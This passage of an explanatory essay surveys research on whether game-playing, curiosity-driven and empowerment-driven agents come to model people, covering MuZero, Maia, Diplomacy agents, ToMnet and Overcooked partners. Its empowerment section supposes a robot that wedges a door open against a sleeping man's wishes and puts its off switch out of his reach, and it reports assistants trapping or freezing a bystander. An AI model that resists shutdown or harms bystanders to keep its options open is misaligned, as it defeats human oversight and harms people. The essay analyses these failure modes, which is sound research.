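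*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up on the same principle, presents the freedom to ignore whatever is unrelated to the task as an advantage, since a model has limited capacity. It becomes a disadvantage when someone changes the task. If designers later decided to reward the robot for comforting people, its latent state might not distinguish the people who needed comfort. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that even for the original reward, MuZero's model is poor at evaluating unseen policies. MuZero performs well anyway, partly because its move probabilities steer the search towards actions for which the model is accurate.

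Some later variants train the latent state on more than these three quantities. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes EfficientZero, which adds a term much like the JEPA prediction loss. This term has the same loophole, because it doesn't increase if the encoder gives A and B the same latent state and does the same for the states that follow them.

### Why a chess player needn't know its opponent

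Leaving people out does no harm in chess because chess is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Write u(x, y) for my expected result when I play strategy x and my opponent plays y. At an equilibrium (x\*, y\*), neither of us can do better by changing strategy alone. My opponent's best result is my worst, so y\* must be the reply that hurts me most, and for every other y:

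u(x\*, y) ≥ u(x\*, y\*)

If I play x\*, an opponent who departs from y\* can't make me worse off. In a balanced game, where equilibrium play gives both sides zero on average, I won't lose on average to anyone, whether a grandmaster, a child or another program. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trace this result to John von Neumann's work of 1928 and credit it for the success of self-play without human data. They point out that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory.

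Equilibrium play guarantees that a player won't lose on average, but a player who knows how people play can sometimes win more. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time, which averages zero against every opponent. If I know that my opponent plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, I can always play paper and win an average of 0.25 points per round. Knowing the opponent helps less in chess, because people make so many mistakes that a near-perfect player can beat them without predicting which ones.

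Real programs only approximate an equilibrium, and an opponent can exploit their mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The attacking programs play Go badly but lure KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts learned to use their strategy without a computer's help. This limits the guarantee, but it doesn't suggest that KataGo needed a model of humans, since the attackers were programs and KataGo's errors were about Go.

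### How well do strong engines predict human moves?

If superhuman play brought knowledge of people, a strong engine should predict people's moves well. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested this on games from Lichess, a free chess site. It used about 500,000 positions for each of nine bands of players, rated from 1100 to 1900 (the site's average was 1525), and counted how often a program chose the move the human had played.

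Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched at most 46%. Weakening the engines didn't make them play more like humans. The deepest-searching version of Stockfish predicted players of almost every level, including weak ones, better than the other versions did. One version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

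McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained a network of AlphaZero's type, which they named Maia, on human games instead of self-play, with 12 million games for each rating band. Its accuracy at predicting human moves reached about 53%, and each version did best on players near the level it had trained on. Adding tree search with even ten simulations per move lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because search shifts the prediction away from moves that look natural to a person and towards the best move.

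An accuracy of 46% is still far above chance, since a typical position offers around thirty legal moves. People play chess to win, so a program that finds winning moves will often choose the moves they play. Leela's search has a crude form of goal attribution built in, because it treats every opponent as trying to win. Its predictions should fail mainly where people play badly, and the results for Maia-2, the successor to Maia, fit this. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model beat the best Leela at predicting moves by 11 percentage points for the weakest group of players (51.7% against 40.5%) but by only 5 for the strongest (53.9% against 48.7%).

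The newest model, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of human moves on a different set of games, on which Maia-2 matches 52.0%. On the same test, the language model GPT-3.5 matched 53.7%, slightly more than Maia-2, although it had the advantage of seeing the earlier moves of the game. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) also built Maia-3's network design into Leela and trained it on engine self-play. This made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, enough to win tournaments against Stockfish. The same design can thus be used to predict human moves or to play strong chess, depending on whether it learns from human or engine games.

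That advantage matters because people don't respond to the position alone. The model in *Otter* (2026) predicts 55.2% of moves when given the history of the game and the players' time, while a version given only the position predicts 47.6%. The best move in a position hardly depends on how the position arose, and not at all on whether the player has nine seconds left, so an engine trained to win doesn't need to learn how people behave when they are short of time. None of these models will get near 100%, because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes, even the same player won't always make the same choice in the same position.

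AlphaZero and MuZero learned to play well without learning to predict weak players, but predicting people, even beginners, seems to require learning a lot of chess. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied positions where Maia-2, which imitates human players, blunders when told to play like a weak player and finds the best move when told to play like a strong one. Simple classifiers trained to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, from the network's internal state were about 96% accurate at every skill setting. Retraining only the output layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest setting from 14.4% to 82.8%. This suggests that even when Maia-2 was imitating weak players, it had most of what it needed to play these positions well.

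Maia also models people narrowly. It only predicts behaviour, so it can't distinguish a player who takes a quick draw because her train is leaving from one who does so for any other reason.

### Seven-player Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War, seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can attack a province or support another player's attack, and since all units are equally strong, a unit attacking alone rarely advances far. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the rules make it impossible to win without help from other players. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they have to form alliances through their moves.

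The game is still zero-sum across all seven players, because they compete for shares of a fixed total. But the inequality that protects a chess player depends on having a single opponent with exactly opposed interests. Suppose two allies want to take a province, and either one can attack while the other supports. Both arrangements work and are equilibria, but if both players attack or both support, they get nothing. An agent that has practised only with itself may settle on always attacking from the north. That works with its own copies but fails with an ally who also expects to attack.

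Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human data. On each turn, a network proposes a few plausible orders for every player, a second network estimates how good the resulting positions are, and an algorithm approximates an equilibrium among the proposals. Both networks then learn from the result. In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck. (It was still exploitable there too, since a program trained to beat it won 90.5% of games.)

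In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of an agent against six copies of another. If the two agents were equally good, the single copy would score a seventh of the total, or 14.3%. Besides DORA, they used SearchBot, which learned from human games and looks one turn ahead, and DipNet, which learned from more than 150,000 human games (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *No Press Diplomacy*). They also trained a "human-started" agent that used nearly the same method as DORA but began with networks trained on human play.

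| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

A lone SearchBot scores almost nothing against six DORAs, so DORA clearly plays well by its own conventions. A lone DORA scores below average against six SearchBots, and it even does badly among copies from another run of the same training, which suggests that each run settled on different conventions. DORA does comfortably beat DipNet, a weaker agent trained on human games, so it can do well against some human-like play. But the agent that started from human data scores more than three times as much as DORA among SearchBots, and human data is the main difference between the two.

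A year later, much the same team presented Diplodocus, which keeps human conventions in view throughout training. The researchers first train a network to imitate human players. During self-play, each simulated player then maximises:

expected score − λ × KL(player's policy ‖ human policy)

The second term penalises a player for departing from what humans would do, and λ sets how severely. Once the search converges, the probability of an order is proportional to its human probability times e^(value/λ). Suppose humans choose an order with a value of 0.25 95% of the time, and a better one with a value of 0.30 the other 5%. The simulated player picks the better order about 8% of the time at a λ of 0.1, and 89% of the time at 0.01. Diplodocus plans as if the other players had a range of λs, including high ones, so it expects them to play roughly like people. It uses a very low λ for nearly all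 its own moves, because it is playing to win.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested this with 62 people in 200 games. Each game had one program and six humans, who didn't know which player was the program. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are wide (about 4 points for Diplodocus and 3 for DORA), and the researchers don't claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to explain by chance.

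Starting from human play wasn't enough by itself. Against a mixed group of other programs, an agent that began with human data and then trained freely scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% or 29% for Diplodocus. Agents trained without the penalty drifted away from human play during training. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

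AlphaZero and MuZero show that superhuman planning doesn't require a model of people in games where two players are opposed, the score is given, and the program can train well enough against a copy of itself. Results in Diplomacy suggest that a planner that needs people's cooperation has to know something about them, and researchers found the same when they paired self-play agents with human players in a kitchen game. How much it has to know remains open. Diplodocus managed with a model that imitated what people do, and it used this model to take their supply centres. A household robot would depend on cooperation far more than a Diplomacy player does, and it couldn't learn what it needed to know about people from self-play, because a copy of the robot wouldn't mind, as a person might, what happened to a jigsaw on the table.

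## Do curiosity and empowerment give an agent any reason to model what people want?

The planners described so far pursued a score that somebody else had set, such as winning a game or carrying plates. Researchers also train agents on intrinsic rewards, which an agent calculates from the state of its own model or from the range of things it could do next. They do this mainly because useful scores can be rare. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used a maze of nine rooms from the video game Doom, in which the agent gets one point for finding a vest and nothing for anything else. An agent that moves at random may never find the vest, and then it has nothing to learn from. The usual solution is to add the two kinds of reward:

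total reward = task reward + w × intrinsic reward

The weight w sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. Some agents use only intrinsic reward. Since nobody has to specify a task for them, one might hope they would learn about people while learning about everything else.

### Three curiosity rewards

The simplest curiosity reward is the model's own prediction error. In Pathak and colleagues' version, an encoder turns each frame into a list of features, and the agent receives:

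reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features of next frame − actual features‖²

Here η is a scaling constant. The agent gets the most reward where its predictions are worst, so it keeps moving on to unfamiliar places. Trained with this reward and no points from the game, it got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

Another approach compares several models. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) trains a group of them, called an ensemble, on the same experience and rewards the agent for reaching situations where their predictions differ. Plan2Explore, the agent in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), does this with latent dynamics like Dreamer's. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024) gives its reward as the variance of the models' predictions, averaged over the N numbers in the latent state:

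reward = (1/N) × Σ variance across models of the prediction for number n

The models start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so their predictions differ in unfamiliar situations and converge as data comes in. An agent can calculate its prediction error only after it has seen what happened, but it can calculate the disagreement between the models for a situation it has only imagined. Plan2Explore can therefore plan a route to places where it expects to learn something. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) still cites Plan2Explore among the ways to explore with a world model.

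The third reward is learning progress, the amount by which the model has improved:

reward = error of old model − error of new model

Suppose a robot in a living room predicts outcomes coded as 0 or 1. It can watch a wall clock and predict whether the minute hand will move on the minute, watch one pixel of an untuned television and predict whether it will be black or white, or watch a woman reading by the window and predict whether she will get up when the dog barks. At first the robot's model gives her a 50% chance of getting up. Then it learns that she gets up when the dog is at the back door, and its forecasts, now made with 90% confidence, are right nine times in ten. The table gives average squared errors.

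| What the robot watches | Old model's error | New model's error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Television pixel | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Woman, while the model is learning | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Woman, once the model has learned | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for prediction error would end up in front of the television, where it would receive a reward of 0.25 indefinitely. Disagreement among the models about the television should fall to zero, because they all eventually settle on the same guess of 0.5. A robot rewarded for learning progress would favour the woman, at least until its model has learned what it can about her.

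### People as a source of surprise

*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a curiosity reward would lead an agent to watch lifelike behaviour without any built-in preference for it. A simulated robot stood in the middle of a room and could only turn on the spot, so it saw the action in at most one quarter of the room at a time. In three of the quarters, spheres stood still, moved back and forth or wandered at random. In the fourth, spheres behaved more like people or animals. Depending on the experiment, they visited objects in turn, chased each other, copied each other's movements, or played peekaboo with the robot by hiding when it stared and coming out when it looked away.

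The robot was rewarded for learning progress, measured by comparing its current model with an older one whose weights were updated more slowly. It observed eight lifelike behaviours, counting the regular and more random versions separately. For seven of them, it needed fewer observations than robots driven by disagreement or other curiosity rewards, and for six it made the best final predictions.

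The spheres followed short programs, and the researchers gave the robot their exact positions, so it didn't have to infer them from images. Still, predicting one of the spheres almost requires attributing a goal to it. This sphere visits objects wherever they are, and Kim and colleagues tested the models with the objects in new places, where a model that had memorised the sphere's usual route would fail. So a curious agent has a reason to learn what people are heading for, as long as this makes them easier to predict.

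Curiosity doesn't have to make an agent compete with others, either. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes two curious agents that played the video game Pong against each other and learned to keep rallies going, which neither would do if trained to win.

But the reward doesn't depend on how anyone else fares. Suppose the robot in the living room has an arm and hides the woman's reading glasses, and its model gives a 50% chance that she will laugh and a 50% chance that she will cry. If the reward is −ln p(what happened), the robot receives 0.69 nats in either case. If she cries every time, the model learns to predict it and the reward approaches zero, so the robot stops hiding her glasses and might hide her shoes instead. The robot would learn very little from someone who was ill in bed and hardly moved, so it would spend its time elsewhere.

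### The noisy television

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991 and quickly ran into the problem of the untuned television, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). No model can predict the random noise on the screen, so an agent can collect reward by watching it forever. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed their learning, although some still learned to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough.

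Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe the difficulty as distinguishing epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's ignorance and shrinks with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data the model gets. They still call exploration around noisy televisions an open problem.

Whether a person's behavior seems random also depends on what the observer can detect. Suppose the woman gets up whenever her phone buzzes in her pocket, but the robot's microphone can't pick up the buzz. To the robot, she gets up at random, though a robot with better hearing could predict her perfectly. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* notes more generally that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a limited view of the scene can cause the same trouble as true randomness. Most of the time, a robot can't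 observe most of people's reasons for acting.

That is why a cure for the television could make a robot ignore people as well. One method that Hou and colleagues compare with their own trains the model to estimate how noisy each outcome is, then subtracts the estimate:

reward = squared prediction error − λ × expected noise

When λ is 1, the television pixel's error and expected noise are both 0.25, so the robot gets no reward for watching it. Both values are the same for the woman with the phone, so the robot gets no reward for watching her either and has no incentive to find out why she gets up.

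Pathak and colleagues change the features instead. They train the encoder to work out, from two successive frames, which action the agent took in between, so it only has to keep what helps to identify the action. They want the features to cover things the agent controls, and things that can affect it, such as a vehicle with another driver, but to leave out things that do neither, such as leaves in the wind. Their examples of distractions include other agents whose movements are hard to predict and irrelevant to the agent's goals. A woman who crosses the room for her own reasons gives no clue to what the robot just did, so the encoder can leave her out. If she flinches when the robot's arm swings towards her, the flinch is a clue, and the encoder has a reason to keep it. That would be useful evidence about what she minds, but the encoder would have no reason to record someone who put up with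 the arm in silence. (The television in the maze slowed this method down too, because the agent's own action changed the channel.)

Learning progress is more promising because it doesn't require the agent to identify noise in advance. Hou and colleagues train a second network to predict how large the old model's error would have been, and reward the agent for the drop in the logarithm of the error. They prove that, under certain assumptions including Gaussian noise, this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. In their experiments, the agent explored more of a maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents with other curiosity rewards. But a robot might need months to learn somebody's reasons, and for the first few weeks its learning curve could be as flat as it is for random noise. Kim and colleagues warn that comparing the current model with a version that is too recent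 can make an agent give up early on things that are hard to learn. To prevent this, they use an old model that is updated slowly.

Newer methods cope well with random noise in simple worlds. The agent in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) visited every state of a 256-by-256 grid despite a region of random colours. A harder test for a robot among people would be a region that only looks random. A JEPA might fail this test because it can leave out what it can't predict. If it leaves out people's choices early on, it can't later discover the reasons for them.

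### Empowerment and a bedroom door

Empowerment rewards an agent for having options. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, using the idea of channel capacity from communication theory, which is the most information a sender can get through a channel. Here the agent is the sender, its next T actions (A) are the message, and the state of the world after those actions (S) is what comes out at the other end. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the formula:

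empowerment = max I(A; S) = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H(S) is the uncertainty about the final state for someone who doesn't know which actions the agent will take, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty for someone who does. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's action sequences. If each action sequence has only one possible final state, the second term is zero, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

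Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor five cells long. A door in front of it leads into the middle of a bedroom three cells wide and two deep, where a man who works nights is asleep in a far corner. He wants the door shut. The robot can stay put or move one cell at each step, and it looks two steps ahead. If the door is shut, the robot can end up in any of the five corridor cells. If it has wedged the door open, it can also reach four of the bedroom cells.

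| Situation | States within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Door shut | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Door wedged open, man puts up with it | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Door wedged open, man gets up and shuts it | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Door wedged open, man switches the robot off | 1 | 0 bits |

The man wants the door shut in all four rows. His wish changes the robot's empowerment only when he does something about it. If he lies awake and puts up with the noise, the robot gains 0.85 bits by wedging the door. If he might switch the robot off, it has a reason to predict how likely that is, and it should leave the door shut if the chance is above about 27%. It might come to model his wishes quite accurately for this purpose. But it would do better still to wedge the door and put its off switch out of his reach, which would bring the number of states back to nine. (Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues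 that a curiosity drive favours seeking control too.)

The result also depends on what counts as a state. Suppose the state includes whether the man is asleep, and the robot can sound a horn while it moves. With the door shut, the robot can end up in any of five positions with the man either asleep or awake, so its empowerment rises by one bit. Once he was awake, the robot could no longer choose whether to wake him, so it would have a reason to let him sleep, which would suit him only by coincidence.

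### Maximising the human's empowerment

Du and colleagues propose to reward an assistant for the human's empowerment instead of its own. They want the assistant to help people without inferring their goals, because a robot that infers the wrong goal can do harm. In their example, a robot operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to guess the goal opens B. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

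They compared the two approaches in a grid where a simulated person was trying to reach a goal and only the assistant could move the heavy blocks in the way. These are the results of 100 trials in which four blocks trapped the person in the centre:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
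| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant mistakenly put a block on the real goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new clues, so both stayed stuck until time ran out. The empowering assistant was slower but never got stuck.

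Du and colleagues then tried the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. When the copilot learned only from the game's own rewards, players landed successfully 17% of the time. When it also received a small bonus for keeping the lander in states from which its later positions could vary widely, a rough substitute for empowerment, they succeeded 33% of the time. With too large a bonus, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander on the ground has few options left. Most things people choose to do also reduce their options.

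Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, extended the approach to more complicated settings. They use effective empowerment, which measures how much influence people's actions have when they behave as they really do, instead of the most influence they could have:

effective empowerment = expected sum over t of γᵗ × I(human's action at t; later state)

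Here γ is the discount factor. Neural networks estimate the information term by learning how much more likely a later state becomes once the human's action is known. If putting an onion in a pot doubles the chance of finished soup, the soup contributes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the estimate.

The researchers tested this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players stood in for the human. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3 with the researchers' assistant, 69.3 with one that acted at random, 39.2 with one that inferred the human's reward, and 5.1 with one that used Du and colleagues' method. The researchers' assistant had a smaller lead in the two other kitchens. In one of them, it waited for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full.

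These results are good evidence that an assistant can be useful without an explicit representation of anyone's goals. It only has to predict what follows from a person's actions. Since it learns this from the person's own behaviour, its predictions will still contain some information about their aims. However, nobody has shown that the Overcooked results hold with real people, and the approach only works if the assistant can observe the person's actions.

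Myers and colleagues also prove that high effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum average reward over a long enough horizon. The proof assumes that people's preferences are equally likely to favour any state of the world, so wanting a glass broken is as likely as wanting it whole. It also assumes that every state can eventually be reached, but a broken glass can't be made whole again. Understanding human values largely means knowing which states people tend to prefer and which losses they can't undo, so the theorem doesn't apply where that knowledge matters most.

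The man asleep in the bedroom shows how this can go wrong. Within three steps of his bed, he can reach all six cells of the bedroom, plus one in the corridor if the door is open. If we count only his position, his empowerment is 2.58 bits with the door closed and 2.81 with it open, so a robot that maximised it would wedge the door open while he slept. In a more serious example from Myers and colleagues, having a child reduces the number of places a family can travel to on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to obstruct that choice for this reason.

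### Bystanders

Homes and hospitals usually contain more than one person, and an assistant may work for only one of them. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) built grid worlds with an assistant, a user and a bystander. In the basic version, the user and the bystander each earn a reward by touching a key and then reaching a star. They can stand on the star at the same time, so they aren't competing. The assistant doesn't know their goals and learns to maximise the user's empowerment, or one of three similar measures such as the number of states the user can reach.

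In one layout, the assistant freed the user from a corner by pushing a box into a narrow hallway, which trapped the bystander. It did this even though it could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, and it never pulled the box back afterwards, though it could have. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. In another version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it learned to do so more and more often. Yang and colleagues had given it no reason to harm anyone, but people in these grids can't walk through each other, so a frozen bystander was presumably less likely to get in the user's way.

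The problem doesn't arise in every space. The researchers designed the grids by hand, with bottlenecks that an assistant could block. But when they moved the key and the goals around within such a layout to make 110 variants, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. Inferring the user's goal wouldn't by itself solve this, because an assistant that pursued only that goal would also have no reason to keep the hallway clear.

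Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward than before. In the sum, a cell that the bystander will never visit counts as much as one on the user's way to the star, so the assistant can give up useful help to keep open a route that nobody needs. To know which routes matter, it would need some idea of where people are trying to go. Yang and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with inferred goals or social norms.

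## Do reinforcement-learning agents come to model their partners?

Researchers can train a network to infer what others are trying to do. They can also train an agent on a task it shares with a partner, then check whether it develops a partner model (an internal representation of the partner's abilities or aims) without being trained to do so.

### The Machine Theory of Mind network

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to represent what others want, believe and intend. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a network called ToMnet to learn something similar by watching other artificial agents. One part summarises an agent's behaviour in past episodes as a list of numbers, and a second part summarises the current episode so far. A third part uses both summaries to predict the agent's next move, the object it will end up taking and the places it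 will pass through.

The agents lived in mazes of 11 by 11 cells with four coloured objects. Each agent had its own reward for each object, usually concentrated on a single favourite, and received a small penalty for every step. ToMnet never received these rewards. When the researchers limited its summary of each agent's past behaviour to two numbers, agents with the same favourite had similar summaries, even when the network only had to predict the next move. ToMnet learned this form of goal attribution because an agent's favourite determines where it goes.

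ToMnet could also distinguish agents that preferred a particular object from agents that took whichever was closest. The researchers gave a fifth of the agents such a high penalty per step that they generally took the nearest object. After observing one agent make a long trip to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would head for orange from anywhere in a new maze. After observing another take the shortest path to a green object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would take whatever was nearby.

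Other agents were blind, so their favourite had no effect on their path. ToMnet's estimate of that favourite stayed at the population average, which was correct given the evidence.

The best-known experiment adapts the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with children. Sally leaves an object somewhere, someone moves it while she is away, and the child has to say where she will look for it. In the maze version, an agent that could see only two cells in each direction passed its favourite object on the way to a star it had to reach first. When it reached the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the swap happened in view, the agent was much less likely to turn back. If it happened out of view, the agent returned to where the object had been. ToMnet could see the whole maze, including the swap, and still predicted that the agent would go back to the old place. However, it wrongly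 predicted that swaps out of view would slightly affect the agent's behaviour.

Researchers dispute whether this amounts to representing a false belief. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a replication that attributes the network's success mainly to patterns in its training data, about 10% of which showed false-belief scenarios. Rabinowitz and colleagues got much the same predictions from a ToMnet trained without any swaps, so memorised examples can't be the whole explanation. The network may have learned the simpler rule that only things that have been within an agent's view affect its next move. That rule fairly describes what these agents know, but it would fail for a person who had been told by phone that the object had moved.

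ToMnet only observes and has no task of its own. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a similar network to help an agent adapt to its partner in Overcooked, the cooking game. The partner's possible "intentions", such as picking up an onion, come from a list the designers wrote in advance, so the network can't attribute any others. The game supplies the correct labels for training.

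### Partner models that nobody asked for

An ordinary reinforcement learner has no such list and no training signal for predicting others, but early evidence suggested that it might model them anyway. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), three agents had to cover three landmarks between them. From the start of an episode, each agent's network activity carried information about which landmarks the other two were heading for.

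*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested when agents come to model their partners. The agent was a standard recurrent network with a hidden state, a memory of 128 numbers that it carried from one time step to the next. It learned from rewards for delivering soup and, early in training, from extra rewards for steps such as filling the pot. It had no special component for modelling others.

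Each partner was a program that could do two jobs, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. The researchers varied partners' speed at each job by making them wait between actions. The agent couldn't observe these speeds directly, but it had an extra action that set which job the partner worked on.

The partner's speeds determine which division of jobs works better. Suppose each job takes six actions per soup, ignoring cooking time. The agent acts every second step, so either job takes it 12 steps. Its partner acts on every step when preparing ingredients but only on every ninth step when serving. If the partner prepares and the agent serves, they can deliver a soup every 12 steps. If they swap jobs, serving takes the partner 54 steps, so they deliver a soup every 54. With a partner that is fast at serving and slow at preparing, it is better for the agent to prepare and the partner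 to serve. The agent can therefore do well with both partners only if it finds out which one it has.

In five small kitchens, agents worked with partners whose combinations of speeds they had not met in training. Agents trained with varied partners delivered more soup than agents that had trained with one partner or had no memory. They were also better at giving each partner the job it was faster at.

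The researchers then trained probes, simple linear classifiers that predict the partner's speeds from the agent's hidden state. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than ones trained on random numbers. They became more accurate as the agent gained experience of its partner, and they did best on agents that had trained with varied partners and could direct them. They did worst on agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't direct them, worse even than on agents that had trained with only one partner.

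A probe can find information that an agent doesn't use. The probes recovered some information about partners' speeds even from the memory of an agent trained with a single partner, which has no need to tell partners apart. This may be because a slow partner leaves the pot empty for longer and the agent remembers the pot. The researchers found better evidence that the agents use their partner models when they replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production fell, then recovered as the agent moved the new partner to the other job. The agent's hidden state also shifted towards the pattern seen with partners like the new one. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest also testing whether an agent that starts with the memory from an earlier episode adapts faster to the same partner.

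Besides being able to direct its partner, the agent had to need help. When the researchers made the agent faster, it settled on a way of working that didn't depend on who its partner was, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn the task at all. They mention this to explain their choice of speed and don't report it as a full experiment. But it matters for more capable systems, because a robot that could cook the whole meal faster alone would have little reason to learn what the person beside it was good at.

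In a final experiment, the agent was blind, receiving only its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding. Its partner prepared ingredients and ranged from reliable to completely random. Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models emerge even without sight. The comparison with agents trained with one partner gives this some support, since both groups had a memory and differed in the partners they had trained with. The comparison with agents without memory is weaker evidence, because an agent that can't see the pot needs a memory just to keep track of the recipe. The researchers report no probes of the blind agents, so the only evidence that these agents modelled their partners is their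 behaviour.

### Cooking with people

All of those partners were programs. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, earlier built a research version of Overcooked to test whether self-play produces good partners for people. They expected that it would not, because a partner's mistake hurts both players. In their example, a program chooses a branch where the best joint outcome is worth 8. If the person then makes the wrong move, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

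Researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the data. One model served as a training partner and the other as a stand-in for a human in tests. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match a program that only imitated people. An agent trained with the first imitation model did much better with the stand-in than the self-play agents did.

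A study with 60 people showed the same pattern less strongly. The agent trained with the human model earned significantly more than the self-play agent (p = 0.01). It earned more than the agents trained without human data in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the other two. The researchers excluded games in which participants mostly tested how the agent would react or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

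The gap was probably smaller with real people because they adapted to the programs. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the upper pot and waited there for soup while its human partner filled the lower one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually would walk in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Another possible explanation, raised by Carroll and colleagues, is that the human model helped only because it exposed the agent to a wider range of situations. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found some support for this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and finished. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them. The table compares this agent with one trained only with the finished versions, by the average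 number of soups each delivered per game with its partner.

| Partner in the test | Trained with all three versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for a human | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Variety in skill made the biggest difference. With 114 human participants, the agent trained on all three versions delivered significantly more soup than one trained with a model of human play. Participants also preferred it, though that result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). This study had less human data than the earlier one, with five games per kitchen, so a better human model might have closed the gap. Still, the winning agent became a good partner for people without any data about them. It had learned to work with slow, clumsy and unconventional partners, and some people play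 that way when a video game is new to them.

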